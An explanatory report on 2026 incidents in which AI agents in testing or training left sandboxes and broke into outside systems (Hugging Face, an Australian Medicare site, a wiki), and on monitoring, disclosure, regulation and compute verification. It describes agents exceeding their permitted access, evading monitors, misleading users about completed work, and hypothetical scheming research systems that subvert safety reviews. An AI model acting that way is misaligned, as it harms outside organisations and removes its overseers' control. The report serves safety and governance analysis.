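According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported on August 4 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately connected the model to the internet instead of isolating it.

More often, someone had left a connection open by mistake. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, the earliest from January 2026, in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that Mythos 5 had published. On July 29 the security company Irregular told OpenAI that some of OpenAI's models had reached the public internet during its tests. One of those tests used the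 name of a real website for its fictional target. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that on September 20 an OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline.

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox meant to be sealed and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August 2026 and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

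This list of cases is incomplete. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The severity of most of those cases is not public.

Harmful runs seem to be rare, but developers run many tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have got online. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. That search missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then ran a much wider search, starting from 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as severe.

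Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened. According to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest of the first three went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The January case went undetected for about seven months. A connection left open for an afternoon is a smaller problem than one that nobody finds until another company has an accident.

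### What the companies paused

Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their work. The table draws mainly on Anthropic's August statement and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the earliest pause, which came after a model took unwanted actions while employees were using it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) covers the restart of its largest run. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports on the September pause.

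| What the company paused | For how long | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: employees' access to a model for long tasks | Ended by July 20 | Restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring |
| OpenAI: research runs of frontier models that could execute code or use internet tools | From July, varying by job | Approved jobs one at a time; many involving Astra were still waiting on August 18 |
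| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Continued on a smaller scale under stricter controls |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Restarted it, but still held back some small experimental runs |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | Resumed without live internet access |
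| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Ended by August 31 | Resumed with new conditions for testers |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Resumed most of it; some tasks still needed manual review or a better monitor |

OpenAI says that pausing came at great cost and delayed its research. The pauses were also selective, with OpenAI moving safety research to the new environments first and Anthropic pausing its internal cybersecurity tests only briefly.

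OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the model sometimes misled users about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking permission. A sandbox helps a developer find such behaviour before release, but it can't contain an agent that customers have given access to their email and files.

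### The conditions for starting again

Anthropic now requires outside testers to run unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards in a sandbox that, by default, has no internet access and whose only outside connection is to the service that runs the model. Testers must verify this isolation before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape before the real test begins, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

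Some of the conditions concern the task itself. Testers have to confirm that a solution exists, because an agent that can't complete a task often looks for another way to do it and may leave the permitted area. They also have to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if someone misconfigures the network. The statement "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and a model that has read it may treat real websites as part of a simulation. Anthropic thinks this contributed to its incidents.

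A monitor must watch each run and end it if the agent leaves its permitted scope. Tests that need the internet can still go ahead, but for unreleased models, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves its scope.

OpenAI has concentrated on who may approve training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that a safety case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as those in these industries.

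Under OpenAI's training guidelines, several senior managers review the documents and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (in Chinese). Training also stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* says OpenAI also recommends storing records of what agents do in a form nobody can alter later. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply when employees or customers use the finished model.

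Under similar October guidance from the US agencies, an operator should confirm that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown controls work before restarting agents after an incident, and should resume only if its senior leaders accept the risk. The guidance is voluntary, and everyone with a veto under OpenAI's guidelines works for the company that wants the run to continue.

### Training on a copy of the web

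OpenAI went further after September and cut frontier training off from the live internet. Agents in training still need to practise browsing, so OpenAI built what it calls an "offline world" of stored web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The agents keep their browsers and coding tools. This is like the hospital's closed test area on a much larger scale, and it has the same drawback, because stored pages go out of date. Agents also can't practise on a live site that changes in response to their actions unless somebody builds a simulation of it.

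*OpenAI goes offline*, in The Vanguard USA, reports that Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks earlier. It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks air-gapping AI data centers would add heavy overhead.

Removing the internet connection left other connections in place. After July, OpenAI kept a few for recording measurements, storing logs and checking identities. When it later set teams of agents to attack its defences, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services, which gave them some limited internet access. An operator can't easily do without the services, because it needs the logs to find out what an agent did. OpenAI says it has since repaired the flaws and tightened the network.

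OpenAI plans to keep its models offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access," but according to Engadget, it hasn't said what those safeguards would be. Without a stated test, outsiders can't tell whether the company reconnects its models because they have become safer or because a competitor is catching up.

### Isolation as designed and as operated

Most of the incidents above happened because people failed to put the planned isolation in place. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have occurred if the environments had been offline as intended, and that seems right. Checking a connection before each test is also much less disruptive than pausing a training run.

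But a plan that relies on people setting up every environment correctly is weak. If an operator makes a mistake in one setup out of every 1,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 2,000 setups is open. If a second barrier fails equally often and independently, the chance that both barriers fail in any of them is about 0.2%. The benefit mostly disappears if one faulty template configures both barriers. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer, the configuration of the environment. It had redirected about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy from April, but says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outsiders.

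Careful setup would not always have been enough. OpenAI meant the July sandbox to be sealed, but it failed. Later attack exercises uncovered previously unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. Agents got out of sandboxes and reached the live internet. But OpenAI reports that it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. If that's correct, a barrier that can't hold forever may still be very useful, because it slows an agent down and makes its attempts visible.

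The monitors then have to work. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found in a pilot review that agents could have kept hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified this.

How quickly staff can respond to a monitor's warning also matters. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging something, and for the most serious alerts staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm or pause the work. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so a response within an hour could have stopped most of the activity. But an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 360 actions in an hour. Anthropic's new live monitor is meant to block dangerous actions before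 they happen. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covers, so work that uses 10,000 chips would need about 2,000 more.

When Anthropic tested its monitors on the first three incidents, the live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Another type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The reasoning described the environment as a simulation, so the monitor treated the actions as harmless.

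The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the testers had switched off the usual safeguards. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes its normal safeguards would have prevented the July attack. But a developer can't measure how well a model carries out cyberattacks while safeguards block its attempts. These tests therefore need the strongest isolation, and some of them took place in environments the developer did not control.

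If isolation and monitoring both fail, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these numbers because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. UK AISI, which had its own incident in August, wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. A developer building an agent therefore needs working barriers well before the agent is finished.

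## What can the public and regulators see when a system runs only inside its developer?

When a company releases an AI model, customers find its faults, and researchers and competitors test it. None of this happens while the model runs only on the company's own network. Outsiders then depend on what the company tells them, what the law requires it to report and what employees leak, unless the model gets into someone else's computers and is detected there.

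Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that developed it, with or without a public release. Some writers reserve the term for systems that nobody outside the company can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, reject that definition because it leaves out models that outsiders can use but that also do sensitive work inside the company, such as helping to train their successors.

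### Why the strongest systems may stay inside

Developers have every model before anyone else can use it, sometimes for months. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out.

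Companies will probably keep more of their best systems to themselves. AI researchers are the scarcest and most expensive people an AI company employs. If a model could do their work, a company with hundreds of researchers might gain the equivalent of millions, which could be worth far more than customers' subscriptions. Releasing the model would also give competitors access to it, which is another reason not to sell it if the company believes the first to build AGI will capture the whole market.

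Companies need customers' money to pay for chips, and the evidence so far mostly shows them delaying releases. But strong internal-only systems exist. OpenAI says that a "highly capable, internal-only research model" was the main driver of July's attack on Hugging Face. A company may also hold a model back for safety, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and outsiders can't observe that model any better than one held back for profit.

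### Apollo Research's two worries

One of Stix and colleagues' main worries is that a company could lose control of an AI system that does AI research. The system might be scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. With access to code, chips and the training of its successors, it could hide copies of itself, weaken monitoring software or spoil safety research. In their example, developers tell a system to improve AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so they give it more work and more freedom. Safety reviews then slow it down, and it learns to get around them because each success brings it more resources.

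Automated research could also make progress too fast for outsiders to follow. Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms currently cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If AI raised that yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, a year's progress at the old pace would take six months, because 9^0.5 = 3. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would make the yearly gain 27-fold and cut the time to four months. With faster progress, the same delay before release would hide more. A company that keeps a model secret for six months is ahead of public knowledge in algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 1.7 at the old pace and 3 at the faster one.

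The other worry is that a few people could gain enormous power without anyone noticing. Large data centers are hard to hide, but if AI improves the software on chips the company already owns, outsiders may see no new construction. An executive and a few trusted researchers could then use the model for political persuasion, cyberattacks or, in the worst case, a coup. Coups have usually needed many people, any of whom might refuse or expose the plot, but AI could do some of their work. Better safety training alone would not remove this danger, because a perfectly obedient system would help the plotters.

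Both scenarios are hypothetical. Some models have schemed in controlled tests, though not competently. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about what companies do with their internal systems.

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. Before employees use a powerful model, the company would test it for scheming and decide who may use it and for what. A technical team would monitor this use, and a separate board would make the final decisions. The company would share test results and safety measures with cleared staff and government agencies, and prepare emergency plans with governments. In return, governments might offer help with security or energy. They also want protection at SL4 or higher by the time AI can replace a top AI researcher, so they are asking for both strong isolation and openness to the government. The public would get only a general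 outline, because they fear that more detail would intensify the race between companies.

### The case for secrecy

A company has good reason to withhold information that might help an attacker, because it can publish the information later but can't take it back once published. For example, if a company announces that it has automated its research, spies learn whom to attack and roughly when a theft would be most valuable. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for more openness, but concedes that hiding a model's existence or abilities gives it some protection.

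Descriptions of safety measures can show a thief or saboteur where the weak points are. They might also help a misaligned model evade its monitors, since text a company publishes may well end up in a later model's training data.

Competitors can learn from disclosure too. Charnock and colleagues, who favour disclosure, accept that it could reveal a new training run long before release. If a company reported that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. Disclosure could therefore threaten public safety as well as profits, because companies in a hurry may take less care and build more dangerous systems.

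Compulsory disclosure might also discourage companies from looking closely for their own failures, because they would have to publish what they found.

### The case against secrecy

METR argues that testing a model just before release comes too late. Someone can steal the weights as soon as they exist. Employees can misuse the model before any customer sees it, and an agent can sabotage research or try to copy its own weights elsewhere while the company is still training it. In 2026, agents in training and testing broke into other organisations' systems, which supports part of this argument.

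METR also thinks people have a right to know what is coming so they can prepare. For example, an image generator without the usual restrictions can make convincing photographs of events that never happened, and people who know this can be suspicious of such pictures. METR wants companies to explain how they decide whether to build stronger models, which dangerous abilities they have found, and how they limit the risks, though it doesn't ask them to publish everything. It also wants independent experts to examine these measures and companies to give much stronger protection to employees who report problems.

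In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months usually passed between a new ability's first appearance and its announcement, and he expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the most powerful AI in the world was trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and a few executive branch officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably end up trusting a misaligned system. If the system was safe, the group would have unprecedented power and a strong temptation to use it.

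Kokotajlo used to think openness was harmful because it would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now expects that, even without openness, rivals will race as hard as they can and the Chinese government will find out. He compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, which hid from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but failed to keep its secrets from the Soviet Union.

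He proposes that once AI passes an agreed level, companies should publish their internal systems' test scores and their reasons for believing the systems are safe. Employees could criticise those reasons in public without permission. At least 10,000 outside researchers would have monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. He is less sure of these proposals than of the argument behind them. The last one would be especially hard to combine with isolation, because an air-gapped model could not take questions over the internet.

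### Where the two sides part

None of these writers wants companies to publish their weights, and most would keep the details of security measures confidential. They disagree partly about how much rivals already know. If there is a 90% chance that a rival has already discovered a breakthrough, announcing it does on average a tenth of the harm it would do if the rival definitely hadn't. Kokotajlo's argument is therefore strongest when the rival is a state with good spies, and weaker when it is a smaller AI company or a criminal group, which may learn about a breakthrough only from the announcement.

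They also disagree about whether a small group can find its own mistakes. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents in 2026 went unnoticed for months, which counts against relying on insiders. But a few outsiders with confidential access might find many of the mistakes that the public would, so these incidents don't show that full public access is necessary.

The hardest disagreement is about whom to trust with sensitive information. Stix and colleagues would give it to government agencies, which could help against a reckless company, but Kokotajlo fears that the company's leaders and the White House would work together to keep it secret. If he is right, confidential reports to the executive branch would go to some of the people the public has most reason to watch.

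*Who Can Say No?* (2026) suggests a compromise in which companies publish information about governance rather than capability, so that competitors gain less. The public could then learn who makes decisions and under what rules. But people could not prepare for a new ability they had never heard of, as in METR's example of the image generator.

### Three gaps in the law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, explicitly cover internal use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would create a federal evaluation programme. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined these measures and the European Union's AI Act as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps. (The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York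 Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.)

The first gap is in which systems the rules cover. Both state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word, so a company could rely on a model for months and still call the work research. The federal bill would require developers to take part in the evaluations, but its only way to enforce this is a ban on releasing models that don't comply, which would not deter a company that never plans to release its model.

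Reports can also go out of date. Both state laws require quarterly confidential summaries of the risks from internal use. Suppose a company assesses a system in January and then trains it a little more every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting. The company decides which changes are important enough to report. The federal bill has a similar weakness because it treats deployment as a single event, while an internal system may gradually move from experiments to everyday work.

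Regulators may still not know which systems exist. The federal bill would let them demand code, training data and weights, but only from a company they already had a reason to ask. Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act makes large developers register with the state, but the register doesn't list their internal systems. The quarterly summaries don't have to include the underlying test data, so regulators can't check them independently.

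The state laws add some useful protections. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in either state if lives are in immediate danger. California's SB 53 also protects certain employees who report dangers, while Kwon and Casper found no equivalent in New York's RAISE Act. Whistleblowers are especially important here because they may be the only people outside management who know that a company has broken the rules.

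The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use." Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal systems, although their reading is untested. But developers must report in detail only on models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators mostly get reports of serious incidents and a general description of the company's safety procedures. As passed in 2024, the Act gives the European Commission stronger powers over general-purpose models from August 2, 2026. The Commission can then fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, but officials still need to know what to ask about.

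Kwon and Casper discuss one remedy, which is to base legal duties on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on it for important work. A company could not then avoid the rules by calling that work research, but regulators would still depend on the company's description of the work. A limit on the total computing power spent running a model would be easier to check, but it would catch some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

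### What companies could disclose

Charnock and colleagues presented their proposal at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. It divides disclosures into four categories, each with its own risks and ways to reduce them:

| Category | Example of a question | Why a company might object | How to reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do internal models differ from public ones, for example in cyberattacks? | The answer could reveal research plans and speed up competitors | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
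| Usage | For how long do models work without human direction? | The answer could reveal methods or attract criticism | Publish a summary and give the details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | The answer could show attackers where the weak points are | Remove sensitive details from the public version |
| Governance | Who may use the models, and which uses does the company forbid? | The answer could expose poor procedures | Let outside reviewers keep their findings confidential |

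Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions that they think companies can answer at little cost or risk. A company would say which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and what safety measures it has. It would also say what share of the changes to its training systems human experts review, and how they do so. The company would report again every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

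Companies already publish some information about systems they run internally. Before releasing Mythos, Anthropic published test results for the model and disclosed a large increase in its cyber abilities. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. These examples show that some disclosure is practical, but in each case the company chose what to publish.

The proposal's main limitation, which Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, is that outsiders often can't verify the reports without access to the models. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, partly because a written record would make false claims easier to expose later. But the record helps expose false claims only if someone outside eventually learns the facts. The 90-day schedule is also better suited to describing normal operations than to warning the victim of an attack.

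### How the Medicare breach came to light

Outsiders learned about OpenAI's unreleased systems through two incidents in 2026. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective discovered one of them without the company's help. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI discussed the incident publicly only after Reuters wrote about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

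OpenAI said, in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised a voluntary framework, but Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, wanted a change in the law. He told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover these events.

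The other incident was a breach of a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An OpenAI agent that lacked a public model's usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into the Medicare site and retrieved some there. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs most of this timeline from government documents, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the announcement.

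| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 (June 18 in the United States) | The agent breaks into the site |
| August 12 at the latest | OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| September 11 | Australian cybersecurity staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm the flaw and take the site offline |
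| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement makes it public |

The public found out 97 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find and record it and another 29 to tell the Australian government, which then took 14 days to tell the public. The usual arguments for secrecy do little to justify OpenAI's 29-day delay, because a private warning to the victim would not have helped thieves or competitors. It would have helped Australia fix the flaw, which remained on a live website for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach.

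OpenAI gave a different reason for the delay. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him apologizing and concluding that "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

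If the deadlines in the American state laws had applied from August 12, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by August 15 under New York's rule or by August 27 under California's. But the report would have gone to an American state agency, which might not have told Australia. It is also doubtful that either law would treat a breach like this one as a critical safety incident.

The public may not hear about an incident even when a regulator knows of it. The documents show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The security chief of the agency that runs Medicare planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The documents came out only on November 23, after a senator had asked for them.

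Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI says it would welcome mandatory reporting. But a reporting duty works only if the company finds the incident. OpenAI found this breach while searching its records after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, that search covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, which a smaller developer might be unable or unwilling to pay. Jason Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email.

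## Can outsiders check an isolated site without exposing its secrets?

Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI chose to send an email. A government that had agreed with a rival to limit AI development would want better evidence than the rival's word. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to open their AI projects to inspection so that rivals have less reason to attack, but an inspector who learns enough to confirm what a site does may also learn how to copy it. No international agreement to limit AI development exists, so most research on how to check compliance is design work.

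### How large a site can stay hidden

Inspectors can only visit a site they know about. Researchers measure the size of AI sites in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, compared with an estimated 750 megawatts for Amazon's Indiana campus.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers with as few as about 10,000 H100-equivalent chips. They cite no study for this figure, but argue more generally that such sites have substations and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure about sites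 with 1,000 chips, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to detect.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches the same figure by looking at cooling equipment. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A building for 10,000 chips needs only 2,000 square meters, and few American commercial buildings of that size have even one cooling tower, so a row of towers would look odd from above. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

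The evidence that satellites can find sites of this size comes from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centers in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

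*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that training on 100,000 H100-equivalents hidden underwater is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. Hardware in a mine or excavated cavity with its own power supply would be much easier to maintain, and the builders could pass off the digging as ordinary mining or civil engineering. This gives a rival one more reason to distrust a buried site.

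How much a hidden site matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 calculations, slightly less than developers used for some near-leading models in 2025. By their figures, 10,000 H100 chips would reach that limit in 1.2 days and 100 would reach it in 117 days, so someone could still break the treaty at a site too small for satellites to find. Two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison set the limit at 10^27, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years to reach.

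Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to relying on finding buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so production is fairly easy to watch. Finding buildings may become less reliable as better methods for training across distant sites let many small data centers act as one. Chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and substations in satellite images and checks them against documents such as permits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%, partly because it looked only for large sites. They estimate that around a million chips may remain unaccounted for, enough for 100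 hidden sites of 10,000 chips each if all were as powerful as an H100.

Finding a building doesn't reveal what happens inside. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it. Isolation removes further clues. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders might detect AI that has escaped human control. They found that outsiders can observe less as systems move from the cloud to fully local machines.

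### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, describes a process in which the operator first declares which large AI clusters it owns and what it runs on them. Inspectors then have to establish that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared computers did nothing else, and that there are no undeclared computers.

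An operator who wants to cheat will choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors have a 99% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 30% chance of finding a hidden site, an operator who builds a hidden site has a 70% chance of avoiding detection, and better monitoring of the declared site wouldn't change that.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks:

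| Layer | What it observes | What it may miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Which programs, models and data the chips use | Anything a tampered or hacked chip conceals | Some versions are common, but probably hackable |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Work disguised as something permitted | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for the chips' total activity | Small jobs within the margin of error | Has unsolved technical problems |
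| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know | Projects with few, loyal staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked systems and human sources | Unclear, and other countries may be unable to check the findings | Already in use |

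Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They outlined a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the layers that rely on chips and devices until there has been much more research and testing. Until then, verification would depend mostly on people.

Automation could make whistleblowing a weaker protection. If 200 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If AI systems do most of the work and only ten people know, the chance falls to about 10%.

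### A site that claims to run only inference

Suppose an operator declares a site with 12,800 H100 chips, in 100 groups of 128, and says the site is used only to answer users' questions. Inspectors want to know whether the operator is secretly training a model there.

Traffic between the groups is probably the clearest signal. If each group serves 10,000 users at the rates used earlier for a sealed site, it sends out about 16 megabits a second. Groups that train a model together and exchange a terabyte of updates every ten seconds need 800 gigabits a second, 50,000 times as much. An inspector could notice the difference without reading any of the data.

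Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead of just watching it. Each group of chips would keep its fast internal links, but its connection to everything else would be too slow for training. At 100 megabits a second, one exchange of a terabyte would take 22 hours. Inspectors would need physical access to install and monitor the limit, but they would not have to see any code.

The limit doesn't stop a single group of chips from training a model by itself. By the treaty draft's figures, 128 H100s could perform 10^24 calculations in about 91 days without sending anything outside the group, so inspectors also need to know what happens within it.

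Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so inspectors could hash the weights and check later that the hash is the same. However, an operator could cheat by leaving that copy alone and training another. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor beside each AI chip that saves snapshots of the chip's memory and compares them with the declared work. They think one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips.

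Inspectors can also compare the site's records with its capacity. The site has 307,200 chip-hours available each day. If its records account for 99% of them, the missing 1% could keep one group of chips running full-time. That group would need about three months to perform 10^24 calculations and about 250 years to perform 10^27, so the gap is too large if the limit is 10^24 but acceptable if it is 10^27.

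An operator could fill the gap with invented records. To catch this, inspectors could pick recorded questions at random and run them again on computers that both sides trust. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of including at least one false record. But a model can answer the same question differently each time, so inspectors have to control for this before they treat a mismatch as fraud.

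A power meter helps much less. It can show that the chips are busy, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would find it hard to tell from power use alone what the chips are doing if a state is trying to deceive them. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could learn what each kind of job looks like on the meter. The problem is worse if the building also houses ordinary servers. If their demand rises and falls by 2 megawatts, that variation could conceal about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

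Even a perfect check for training would miss some of the danger. A site that only runs inference could still be used for AI research, or to generate practice attempts for training a model elsewhere. Scher and colleagues consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Confirming that a site only runs inference therefore becomes less reassuring as models get better at research.

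### Where to put a site that inspectors will visit

The draft treaty would move almost every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (around $500,000 in 2025) into declared and monitored sites. Operators would try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. Scher and colleagues compare this to the START I treaty of 1991, which barred the United States and the Soviet Union from keeping long-range missiles at space-launch sites. They consider separation desirable but not essential, because many data centers already house both kinds of machine and separating them might be more trouble than monitoring them together.

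The same reasoning favours keeping AI sites off military bases. A government can plausibly refuse to let foreign inspectors onto a base because they might see unrelated secrets, and the inspectors could not tell whether that was the real reason. The excuse is weaker if the AI site is outside the base. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often. Such agencies may not accept a treaty otherwise, but the exception would also make their sites attractive places to cheat.

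Inspectors also need to be able to reach the sites, and one suggested rule would put every cluster within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Operators could not spread chips across so many sites that monitoring became impractical, which limits the dispersal that Mazarr recommends for surviving an attack. The treaty draft does not require sites to be far from cities. Scher and colleagues expect that other countries could probably shut down a data center that broke the rules without much collateral damage.

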